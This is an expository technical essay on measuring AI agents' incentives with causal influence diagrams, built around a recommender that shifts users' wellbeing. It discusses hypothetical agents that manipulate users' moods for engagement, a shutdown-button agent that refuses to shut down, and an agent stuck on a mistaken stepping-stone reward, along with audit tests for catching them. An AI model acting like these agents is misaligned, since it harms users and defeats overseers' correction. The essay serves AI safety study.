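The rule becomes simpler if the decision affects utility only through $H$. The sign of $D \to H$ then appears twice in the product and cancels out, leaving only the sign of $H \to U$. If a feed makes money only through its users' moods, its developers need to know only whether happier users bring in more money, and not which posts improve those moods, provided that the effect runs in one direction.

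The agent doesn't have to be optimal either, since any single tone that gives it more utility than the default must be more constructive. But the guarantee doesn't cover a suboptimal agent that randomises, because it could gain a lot of utility from an occasional constructive post while its other posts do even more damage to wellbeing.

When all the signs agree, the highest decision is best in every context, so the agent doesn't need to observe anything before choosing. Wellman calls the choice "obvious" in such cases. Most systems that people worry about face harder decisions.

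### When the signs conflict

Now suppose that constructive posts are a little dull, so they directly reduce engagement, but contented users come back more often. Then $a$ is negative and $b$ is positive. Here are two such recommenders:

| $(a,b)$ | Sign of $D \to H$ | Sign of $H \to U$ | Sign of $D \to U$ | $a+b$ | Optimal $D$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.5, 1)$ | $+$ | $+$ | $-$ | $0.5$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
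| $(-2, 1)$ | $+$ | $+$ | $-$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

The two recommenders have the same arrows with the same signs, but the first makes its users happier and the second makes them unhappier. The path through wellbeing is positive and the direct arrow is negative, so the sum is a question mark. In both models the decision's total effect on utility does have a definite direction. It is up in the first and down in the second, but the signs don't contain enough information to show which. (Liu and Wellman distinguish this from cases where the relationship really does change direction.)

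Conflicting signs also explain the awkward cases among the earlier recommenders. When $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, the agent moves wellbeing in the direction that increases its own utility. The $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$ recommenders, which move wellbeing the other way, both have conflicting paths. Conflicts also become more likely as a diagram grows. If each path were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, two paths would agree half the time, but five would all agree only one time in sixteen.

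To resolve the conflict in the recommender, we only need to know which of $a$ and $b$ is larger in size, not their exact values. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) builds on this idea by marking some influences as strong and others as weak, and letting strong influences outweigh conflicting weak ones. This can work well, but long paths require care. Suppose an influence on a true-or-false variable counts as strong if it changes the probability by more than 0.5. By Wellman's formula, two strong links of 0.6 in a row change the probability at the end by only 0.36, so a direct influence of $-0.4$ would outweigh them even though it counts as weak.

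Another approach is to use numbers only where the signs conflict. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) describes an algorithm that finds the part of a network where the trade-off lies, which would show an auditor what to measure. Liu and Wellman's algorithm removes variables one at a time, using exact probabilities, until the remaining signs determine the answer. They tested it on 10,000 random ten-variable networks in each of four settings. On average, it removed between 70% and 86% of the variables that a full calculation would have removed, so it still did most of the numerical work. They also prove that resolving such trade-offs is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large network.

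Liu and Wellman acknowledge that someone who has to specify all the numbers as a fallback for a signed model might as well use them for everything. They suggest that this is perhaps the main reason qualitative methods had seen little practical use.

### Decisions that respond to an observation

An agent that observes something before choosing may raise its decision in one context and lower it in another. Mr Jones waters his lawn more when the forecast is sunny, and we might want to predict this without knowing exactly how much water his grass needs. Economists call the study of such questions monotone comparative statics, which grew out of work by the mathematician Donald Topkis.

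Let $v(d, s)$ be the agent's expected utility from decision $d$ after observing $s$. The function has increasing differences if, for any two decisions $d' < d''$, the gain from choosing the higher one,

$$v(d'', s) - v(d', s),$$

never falls as $s$ rises. If the best decision is always unique, it then never falls as $s$ rises either. To see why, suppose the agent did choose a lower decision after a higher observation. At the lower observation, the higher decision was better. Its advantage can't have shrunk, so it must still be better at the higher observation, which contradicts the agent's choice.

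Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for optimal choices to move in one direction. The central idea, as Quah and Strulovici put it, is that it is enough for the gain from the higher decision to cross zero only once, from negative to positive, as $s$ rises. Increasing differences guarantee this, but the gain could also fall and rise again, as long as it doesn't go back below zero. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that much weaker conditions suffice for comparing only two cases, which can even be two decision makers with related objectives, such as a monopolist and a social planner.

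For a small worked case, let the recommender see whether a user is a newcomer ($s=1$) or a regular ($s=2$). Regulars' engagement depends twice as much on how they feel, so $U = aD + sH$, with $H = D$ as before. Moving the tone one step towards constructive gains the agent $a + s$, which is larger for regulars. The optimal tone for regulars is therefore never less constructive than for newcomers, whatever the value of $a$:

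| $a$ | Optimal tone for newcomers | Optimal tone for regulars |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $-1.5$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| $-3$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

The prediction is correct in every row, but it compares one group of users with another, not with how the same users would have fared under the default posts. The agent helps everybody in the first row and harms everybody in the last. We again need the size of $a$ to tell which row we are in.

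Signs on separate arrows can't express increasing differences, because that condition concerns how the decision and the observation interact. As Carter notes, Wellman's networks have additional marks for such interactions, called synergies. At a utility node, a positive additive synergy is the same as increasing differences. This mark would distinguish the two shutdown-button agents, since pressing the button raises the gain from shutting down from $-1$ to $1$ for the obedient agent and lowers it from $1$ to $-1$ for the other. It wouldn't rule out an agent that never shuts down.

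### An agent that wants the middle

Sometimes the arrow from $H$ to utility has no single sign. Suppose miserable users log off, contented users go out to see friends, and users who feel neither good nor bad keep scrolling. Let $s$ be a user's wellbeing before seeing any posts, which the recommender observes, and let $H = s + D$ be her wellbeing afterwards. The agent's utility is $U = -H^2$, which is highest when $H = 0$.

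| $s$ | $U$ for $D = -1,\ 0,\ +1$ | Optimal $D$ | $H$ with default posts | $H$ with the agent's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-4,\ -1,\ 0$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| $0$ | $-1,\ 0,\ -1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $+1$ | $0,\ -1,\ -4$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $0$ |

The agent cheers up unhappy users and brings happy ones down. If the two groups are the same size, average wellbeing is 0 with or without the agent, so an audit of the average alone would show no effect.

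Monotone comparative statics applies here in reverse. As $s$ rises, the gain from a more constructive tone falls, so the optimal tone becomes less constructive. We can therefore predict how the agent responds to its observation, but the same response helps one group and undermines the other.

Wellman allows a sign to hold only in a given context, which gives us most of what we want. The decision has a positive influence on utility for users who start at $-1$ and a negative one for users who start at $+1$. But the analyst has to know roughly which value of $H$ the agent prefers. If the agent preferred $H = 5$, it would show constructive posts to everybody.

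### Signs in diagrams drawn for AI agents

Signs could be useful to AI agents, since some now draw causal influence diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a diagram of its task before it acts. The agent then reads the diagram as text and updates it as it learns more. On a benchmark of risky coding tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method and 31% with a prompt that only told it to be safe.

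The arrows in these diagrams have no signs. To add an arrow, the model calls a function that takes the parent node, the child node and a description in ordinary language. A second function checks for structural errors such as cycles and disconnected parts, but doesn't check the direction of influence.

In one of Hahm and colleagues' examples, a program might create a user account without permission. The diagram has arrows to "Unauthorized User Creation" from both the decision to run the code and the decision to reject the task. Only the descriptions distinguish the two effects, stating that running the code can lead to the unauthorised account and rejecting the task can prevent it.

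The unauthorised account is also a utility node, which by the usual definition is something the agent maximises. Read literally, the diagram describes an agent that tries to create unauthorised accounts. The language model has to infer from the node's "safety" label and the wording that less is better. It seems to do this well enough for the method to help, but Hahm and colleagues' comparisons don't separate the effect of the arrows from that of the sentences attached to them.

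Adding a sign to each arrow would be easy, and software could then apply Wellman's rules. In this example, running the code has a positive effect on completing the task and a negative effect on safety, so the overall effect would be marked with a question mark. That would correctly flag a trade-off, but the agent would still have to judge how likely the unauthorised account is and how much harm it would do.

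## Measuring how strong an incentive is

When signs conflict, we need to quantify the effect along each arrow to know which effect is larger. The "strength" of an incentive can mean either the stakes, which are how much utility the agent gains or loses through wellbeing, or the movement, which is how far the agent shifts wellbeing. An agent can have tiny stakes and still cause a large movement, or the reverse.

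### Stakes and movement

The stakes are a thousand times larger for the $(0,1)$ recommender than for the $(0,0.001)$ recommender, but an exact optimiser raises wellbeing by one unit in both cases because it takes any gain, however small.

Few real systems optimise exactly. A softmax agent usually picks the better options but sometimes picks worse ones. Suppose ours chooses each tone with probability proportional to $\exp(10U)$, and write $k = a+b$, so that $U = kD$. The constructive, default and inflammatory tones then have weights $e^{10k}$, $1$ and $e^{-10k}$, and since $H = D$, average wellbeing is

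$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \frac{e^{10k} - e^{-10k}}{e^{10k} + 1 + e^{-10k}}.$$

At $(0,1)$ the weights are about 22,026.47, 1 and 0.00005, so the average is $22{,}026.47 / 22{,}027.47 \approx 0.99995$. At $(0,0.001)$ they are 1.01005, 1 and 0.99005, so the average is $0.02 / 3.0001 \approx 0.0067$. The stakes are a thousand times larger for the first agent, and it moves wellbeing about 150 times as far as the second does.

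Movement depends on $a+b$, while the stakes depend on $b$, so one can be large when the other is close to zero. At $(1, 0.001)$ the softmax agent raises wellbeing by almost a full unit, although almost none of its engagement comes through wellbeing. At $(-0.999, 1)$ a unit of wellbeing adds a full unit of engagement, but constructive posts directly reduce engagement by nearly as much, and average wellbeing rises by only 0.0067. Movement is the quantity to use for judging how users are faring now, while the stakes matter more for predicting what the agent would do if it found a new way to influence people's moods.

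Stakes also depend on the units of utility. If we multiply the utility of the $(0,0.001)$ recommender by 1,000, we get the $(0,1)$ recommender, which has the same optimal policy but a thousand times the stakes. That difference is meaningful only if we measure both utilities in a common unit, such as clicks. Without one, we can compare only quantities within a single agent, such as the share of its gain over the default posts that comes through wellbeing. This share is $b/(a+b)$, which is 1 for both recommenders and $-1$ at $(2,-1)$.

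For a softmax agent, multiplying utility by 1,000 has the same effect on behaviour as raising the coefficient on utility in the exponent from 10 to 10,000. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has high stakes and chooses carelessly or has low stakes and chooses carefully.

### Measuring the stakes in utility

The most direct measure of the stakes is the natural indirect effect behind the instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues ask only whether this effect is zero, but we can also report its size. With the default posts as the baseline,

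$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{H_0}] = bD^*.$$

The sign shows whether the agent's effect on wellbeing helps the agent, not whether it helps the user, so $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ both score 1.

The number can also depend on which posts we hold fixed. Suppose engagement is 1 when posts are constructive and users are happy, and 0 otherwise. If an agent shows constructive posts and wellbeing falls back to its default level, engagement drops from 1 to 0. But if we start from the default posts and raise only wellbeing, engagement stays at 0. The path through wellbeing therefore contributes either 1 or 0. The direct path has the same ambiguity, so we can't in general divide an agent's utility into shares that add up to 100%.

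Value of control is the extra utility the agent would get if it could set wellbeing itself. It is a worse measure of the stakes because it is zero at $(0,1)$, where the agent's whole payoff depends on wellbeing. With $b$ fixed at $-1$, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 to 1 raises the value of control from 0 to 1 to 2, although wellbeing matters equally to engagement in all three cases. Value of control measures how far the agent falls short of what it wants, which helps predict what it would do with more power.

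### Measuring influence in bits

In their 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues left "how to quantify an agent's degree of influence" to future work. A companion post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues lists some existing candidate measures, including channel capacity, performative power (roughly, how much a platform can change its users' behaviour) and power in Markov decision processes (roughly, an agent's ability to achieve many different goals). The post distinguishes influence from adaptation, which is how quickly and effectively an agent adjusts when its environment changes. A language model has more influence when it talks to millions of people than when it talks only to its developers, but it doesn't necessarily adapt any better.

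Information theory offers measures that avoid units of utility altogether. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, measure the strength of an arrow by what would change if somebody cut it. To cut the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, we feed $Y$ a random value drawn from the overall distribution of $X$, regardless of what $X$ actually is. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original distribution $P$ of all the variables and the distribution $P_{\text{cut}}$ after the cut:

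$$C_{X \to Y} = \sum_{v} P(v) \log_2 \frac{P(v)}{P_{\text{cut}}(v)}.$$

If $X$ is the only parent of $Y$, this measure equals the mutual information between them, the number of bits one variable reveals about the other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains that one requirement behind the measure is that deleting an arrow of zero strength leaves a diagram that still fits the distribution.

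In the recommender, $H = D$, so the strength of $D \to H$ is the unpredictability of the tone. The softmax agent scores about 0.0007 bits at $(0,1)$, where it reliably makes its users happier, and 1.585 bits, almost the maximum, at $(0,0.001)$, where it chooses nearly at random. An exact optimiser scores zero in both cases. If every user always sees constructive posts, replacing each user's posts with a random draw from those that users see changes nothing. The measure suits a scientist who wants to explain why outcomes vary, but it gives a score of zero to a feed that makes everybody equally miserable, because that feed causes no variation.

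We could instead calculate the strengths as if the tone were uniformly random. The arrow $D \to H$ then has a strength of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The arrow $H \to U$ has the same strength whenever $b$ isn't zero, because three levels of wellbeing produce three distinct levels of engagement, whether these are 1 apart or 0.001 apart. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies a version of the measure to one state at a time, which can identify situations where an agent's actions make a difference.

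Empowerment measures what an agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect. If we use wellbeing as the outcome, it is

$$\max_{p(d)} I(D; H),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and we choose the distribution over tones that makes it as large as possible. By a rule in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), perfect control over $N$ equally likely, distinguishable states gives $\log_2 N$ bits. The recommender can reach three levels of wellbeing, so its empowerment is 1.585 bits. If $H = D^2$, it can reach only two levels, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

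Engagement doesn't appear in the formula, so all six recommenders are equally empowered. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to a person acting alongside a robot. It stresses that the distribution that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to predict what the person will do.

| $(a,b)$ | $H$, exact optimiser | Average $H$, softmax agent | Indirect effect | Value of control | Strength of $D \to H$, softmax agent (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
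|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | $+1$ | $0.99995$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0.0007$ | $1.585$ |
| $(0,-1)$ | $-1$ | $-0.99995$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0.0007$ | $1.585$ |
| $(0,0.001)$ | $+1$ | $0.0067$ | $0.001$ | $0$ | $1.585$ | $1.585$ |
| $(2,-1)$ | $+1$ | $0.99995$ | $-1$ | $2$ | $0.0007$ | $1.585$ |
| $(-2,1)$ | $-1$ | $-0.99995$ | $-1$ | $2$ | $0.0007$ | $1.585$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $+1$ | $0.99995$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0.0007$ | $1.585$ |

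The last four columns are identical for $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ because mutual information, like utility, doesn't change when we relabel $H$. No measure with this property can show the direction of the agent's influence.

### Goal-directedness

Another approach measures how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure based on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

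For each expected utility that an agent could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actual decisions, and score how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess would:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big].$$

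Here $\pi'$ ranges over those most random policies, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at decision $D$. With only one decision, the most random policies are softmax policies with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ was 10 in our example. A negative $\beta$ describes an agent that favours low utility.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is $+1$ if it gets the cheese and $-1$ if it doesn't. The best prediction has $\beta = \log 2$ and an average log-probability of $-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

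The softmax recommender scores 1.098 at $(0,1)$, out of a maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, and 0.00003 at $(0,0.001)$. MEG therefore depends on what the agent does, not on the stakes. It also avoids the problem with units, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged.

MEG doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues a utility from one that pursues its negative, because "any number other than zero" includes $-1$. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. If wellbeing is the candidate utility, exact optimisers at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ both get the maximum score, although the first maximises wellbeing and the second minimises it. The $(1,0)$ recommender also gets the maximum, even though wellbeing is only a side effect of its choices.

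MacDermott and colleagues discuss this in a footnote. They say that a high score means the agent's performance is unlikely to be an accident, and this can be as true of terrible performance as of excellent performance. They suggest that one could multiply the score by the sign of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U],$$

but keep the unsigned version for simplicity. With wellbeing as the candidate utility, the signed version would give 1.099 at $(0,1)$ and $-1.099$ at $(0,-1)$, which is the distinction we want.

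The sign is relative to random choice, however, which may be the wrong baseline. The feed in the earlier example can show zero, one or two adverts, which cause annoyance of 0, 1 or 5, and it shows one. Random choice would cause an average annoyance of 2, so the feed's signed score for annoyance is negative, about $-0.12$, even though the feed annoys people more than a page without adverts would.

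### Calculating goal-directedness

For an agent that makes a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues use a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their algorithm starts with an initial value of $\beta$ and works backwards from the last decision to value each action, assuming that later choices also follow a softmax rule. It then uses these values to form a softmax policy. If the real agent gets more utility than this policy, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and if it gets less, the algorithm lowers $\beta$. It repeats these steps until the agent and the policy get the same utility. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as $\beta$ varies, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak. For an agent that is exactly optimal, $\beta$ grows without bound, but the score still converges.

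If nobody knows the agent's utility function, the algorithm can fit one with a neural network while it adjusts $\beta$. It may not find the best utility function, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the best score. The fit could also recover the direction of the agent's influence, which the score leaves out. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the fitted utility leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, but their product, which also stays the same, shows which outcomes the agent favours.

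The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. It gets $+10$ at the goal, $-10$ on the cliff and $-1$ elsewhere. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues replaced some of the agent's choices with random ones. In another, they tested optimal policies for goals of different sizes.

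| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random choice 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random choice 80% of the time | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

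As expected, scores fell as the agent's choices became more random. MacDermott and colleagues also report that scores for the actual reward fell as the goal got easier, although the score rose slightly between three squares and four. Their explanation is that success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. The scores in the last column stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the actual reward did. For the one-square goal, the search probably got stuck, because the utility function it found scored below the actual reward.

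These experiments were small and ran on a laptop. To use the method on a deployed recommender, we would need to be able to run different policies on its users. The score also depends on which variables we measure. If the recommender is steering people's moods and nobody records them, MEG may be misleadingly low. One theorem shows that if the tone affects engagement only through wellbeing, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards wellbeing as towards engagement, when we allow any utility function over each. An auditor could then look for evidence in wellbeing without having to measure engagement.

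### Elasticity

A designer who adds an incentive may want to know how much it changes the agent's behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a November preprint, proposes a measure called incentive elasticity for personal AI agents that run for weeks or months. The incentives, or "levers", include bonuses, permissions, bigger models and larger thinking budgets.

To see what such a measure might capture, suppose we give our recommender a bonus of $w$ for each unit of wellbeing, so that $U = (a+b+w)D$. At $(0,-1)$ an exact optimiser ignores the bonus until $w$ passes 1, and then switches from inflammatory posts to constructive ones. A softmax agent responds gradually. For small bonuses, its users' average wellbeing rises with $w$ at a rate of 10 times the variance of $D$. This rate is about 6.7 at $(0,0.001)$, where the agent is nearly indifferent, but only 0.00045 at $(0,1)$, where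 it has a clear favourite. The rate is also 0.00045 at $(0,-1)$, because it measures how easily a bonus would change the agent's behaviour rather than what the agent does now. It therefore doesn't distinguish the recommender that helps its users from the one that makes them miserable.

Su's formula measures something else:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{ROI} / \mathrm{ROI}}{\Delta \ell / \ell}.$$

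Here $\ell$ is the level of a lever, and ROI is the value of the tasks the agent completes divided by their cost. The elasticity is the percentage change in the principal's return for each percentage change in the lever. If a designer switches to a more expensive model that behaves identically, the return falls and the elasticity is negative, although behaviour hasn't changed. An agent might also work much harder without changing the return, because value and cost rise by the same proportion. A near-zero elasticity therefore doesn't imply that the lever never entered the agent's decision, although Su interprets it that way.

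Su recommends changing one lever on randomly chosen tasks while holding the others fixed. This protocol is sounder than the formula, and it could measure a change in behaviour or in users' wellbeing instead of a return.

All of Su's elasticity estimates come from a simulator, in which Su wrote the rule for how the agent responds to incentives. Su acknowledges that the rule's weights are modelling choices, not estimates from a real system. Cutting the agent's permissions had an elasticity of about 1, while increasing its thinking budget had an elasticity of $-0.30$. Bonuses, base pay and length of service all had elasticities close to zero. The largest effects thus came mostly from changing what the agent could do or what it cost, rather than what it stood to gain.

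Su also tested real language models on 60 tasks under four conditions, for 240 runs in total. Telling the model in its prompt that its bonus and continued employment depended on success lowered the success rate from 90% to 87%, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.62$). Su concludes that such framing does nothing, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because three of the four kinds of task were so easy for the models that only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement.

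The other comparison raised success on those scheduling tasks from 60% to 100% with the neutral prompt. The abstract gives $p = 0.008$ for this result, but the body of the paper gives $p = 0.032$ and reports 0.008 for the persuasive prompt. More importantly, Su sent the more valuable tasks, including the scheduling ones, to a different and more expensive model with a larger thinking budget, and allowed a second attempt after a failure. The result therefore shows that a better-equipped system does better, not that one agent responds to a stronger incentive. Su doesn't calculate an elasticity from this experiment, but by Su's formula it would be negative with the neutral prompt, even though the system completed every task. Costs rose almost fivefold, so the return fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

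## Testing whether the agent helps or undermines the principal

Most measures of an incentive's strength give the same score to a recommender that makes its users happier and one that makes them miserable, because they don't depend on what the principal wants. We can account for this by adding the principal's utility, $V$, to the fully specified model. The principal wants wellbeing to be high, so $V = H$. The agent doesn't maximise $V$, so adding it doesn't change the agent's choices, but it lets us judge them by what the principal wants.

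We could judge them in two ways:

- An agent passes the outcome test if its optimal policy gives the principal higher expected utility than the baseline does: $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V] > \mathbb{E}[V_0]$.
- An agent passes the motive test if $H$ enters the agent's utility with the same sign as it enters the principal's. For the recommender, this means $b > 0$.

(A motive in this sense isn't an intention. The $(-2,1)$ recommender has a motive to raise wellbeing, but it lowers wellbeing without intending to.)

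With the default posts as the baseline, the six recommenders do as follows:

| $(a,b)$ | Optimal $D$ | $V$ | Outcome test | Motive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | Pass | Pass |
| $(0,-1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | Fail | Fail |
| $(0,0.001)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | Pass | Pass |
| $(2,-1)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | Pass | Fail |
| $(-2,1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | Fail | Pass |
| $(1,0)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | Pass | No answer |

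The outcome test depends on the sign of $a+b$ and the motive test on the sign of $b$. They disagree only when $a$, the effect along the direct path, has the opposite sign to $b$ and is larger in size. Equivalently, the tests agree when the natural indirect effect, $bD^*$, is positive and disagree when it is negative. So although the natural indirect effect can't separate helping from harming, we can use its sign to check whether we need to choose between the tests.

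### The case for each test

The main argument for the outcome test is that users have to live with the outcome. It is also the easier test to carry out. We can randomly assign some users to the default posts and others to the recommender's choices, then compare how they feel. We don't need to know $a$ or $b$, and the agent doesn't have to be optimal.

But a system that passes the outcome test may later fail it. Suppose constructive posts lose their novelty and $a$ falls from 2 to 0.5 in the $(2,-1)$ recommender. Then $a+b$ is $-0.5$, and the system switches to inflammatory posts. It already gained from unhappy users before the change, but the outcome test did not reveal this.

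The motive test does give that warning. If the agent could set wellbeing separately from the tone, it would choose $H=+1$ when $b$ is positive and $H=-1$ when $b$ is negative. The motive test therefore gives the result the outcome test would give for a more powerful version of the same agent. This is a good reason to prefer the motive test when the concern is what a system will do as it becomes more capable, but a pass offers little reassurance about how the $(-2,1)$ recommender affects its current users.

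The motive test is harder to apply, because ordinary records of tone, wellbeing and engagement may not reveal $b$. $b$ may also have no single sign, as with the feed that earns most from users who feel neither good nor bad. And the right sign doesn't help much if the agent can get more reward from something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward, $M$, for reaching the designers' real goal. By mistake, it also receives a small reward for a stepping stone towards that goal, and can average $M/20$ by staying there. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state, which brings the average reward for trying below $M/20$. So the agent stays on the stepping stone, although its reward for the goal has the right sign and is 20 times the average it gets by staying.

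### Compared with what?

The default posts are only one possible baseline. We could also compare the recommender with having no recommender, or with the best posts it could have shown. Suppose that without the recommender users would see more of their friends, and their average wellbeing would be $0.5$. The table shows how much higher or lower wellbeing is under each tone:

| Posts | Against the default posts | Against no recommender | Against the best available posts |
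|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | $+1$ | $+0.5$ | $0$ |
| Default mix | $0$ | $-0.5$ | $-1$ |
| Inflammatory | $-1$ | $-1.5$ | $-2$ |

The default mix is harmless, mildly harmful or a full unit short of what users could have had, depending on the column.

A default action is a sensible baseline for a company deciding whether to replace its current feed. But the company also chooses the default. If it makes inflammatory posts the default, a recommender that shows them no longer lowers anyone's wellbeing relative to the baseline.

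Comparing the recommender with no recommender avoids that trick, but "no recommender" could mean switching it off tomorrow or never having built it. A feed that has crowded out its users' friendships might look helpful compared with switching it off, because its users would now be lonely without it, but harmful compared with never having built it. Carey and Everitt's caution condition guards against a similar kind of dependence.

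If the baseline is the best available action, no policy can beat it, and we can only measure how far the agent falls short. This demanding standard doesn't distinguish harming people from failing to help them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought his loyal caddie Robin new clubs every season, we might well say that keeping them harmed Robin. The two versions have the same causal structure and differ only in what Robin could reasonably expect.

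For an AI system, too, the baseline has to come from outside the model. Someone has to decide what users are owed, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every number in the model.

### Counterfactual harm

The outcome test compares averages, so gains for some people can hide losses for others. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, separate the two. For an action $d$ and a default action $\bar d$, their definitions of expected harm and expected benefit amount to

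$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ V_{\bar d} - V_d)\big], \qquad \text{benefit} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ V_d - V_{\bar d})\big].$$

Each comparison keeps the exogenous variables fixed, so it concerns the same person under two different actions. Subtracting harm from benefit gives the difference in expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_d] - \mathbb{E}[V_{\bar d}] = \text{benefit} - \text{harm},$$

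and an agent therefore passes the outcome test exactly when the benefit is larger than the harm.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, so the outcome test can't distinguish between them.

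Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would also have died without it, so its harm is 0 and its benefit is 0.3. Under treatment 2, half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment. That half makes up a tenth of all patients, so the harm is 0.1 and the benefit is 0.4.

A doctor who cares only about the recovery rate has no reason to prefer treatment 1, even though her motive is the one patients would want. An agent can therefore pass both tests and still do needless harm.

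The same measure captures the effects of the feed that moves everyone to a middle level of wellbeing. With equal numbers of happy and unhappy users, the feed leaves average wellbeing unchanged, but its benefit and harm are both 0.5.

Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility that the agent maximises. In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an expected return of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her \$80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a \$100 loss into a \$2,000 loss. If $\lambda$ is above about 12, the assistant makes the trade instead. An ordinary penalty on variance never leads to the trade, because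 the trade doesn't reduce the variance of her return, whereas shrinking or cancelling the investment does.

They also prove that no objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome can avoid this problem in general. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well for the user on average and cause less harm. If the user's utility depends enough on outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Maximising the penalised utility never leads to such an action.

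Calculating these results requires knowing more than recovery rates. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would recover untreated and patients who would die untreated. The harm would be 0 if only patients who would die untreated had the allergy, and 0.2 if only those who would recover untreated had it. A clinical trial would give the same recovery rates in all three cases, and we couldn't tell which was true because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it. With trial data alone, we can put limits on the harm but can't calculate it.

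Even so, the potential gains look large. Richens and colleagues apply their measure to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective disorder. A dose slightly lower than the one that reduces symptoms most cuts the harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%. The calculation assumes that a patient's unexplained changes in symptoms would be the same with and without the drug, which nobody can check directly.

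Beckers and colleagues object mainly to the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction worse than the patient's illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, though innocently. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by definition.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and nothing is harmful compared with itself. We should compare the medicine with no treatment to find out whether it harmed the patient, and compare a negligent doctor's treatment with the guidelines to find out whether she harmed him. That seems right, but it means we can't say whether an agent did harm until we specify what we are comparing its action with.

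### Harm with a default utility

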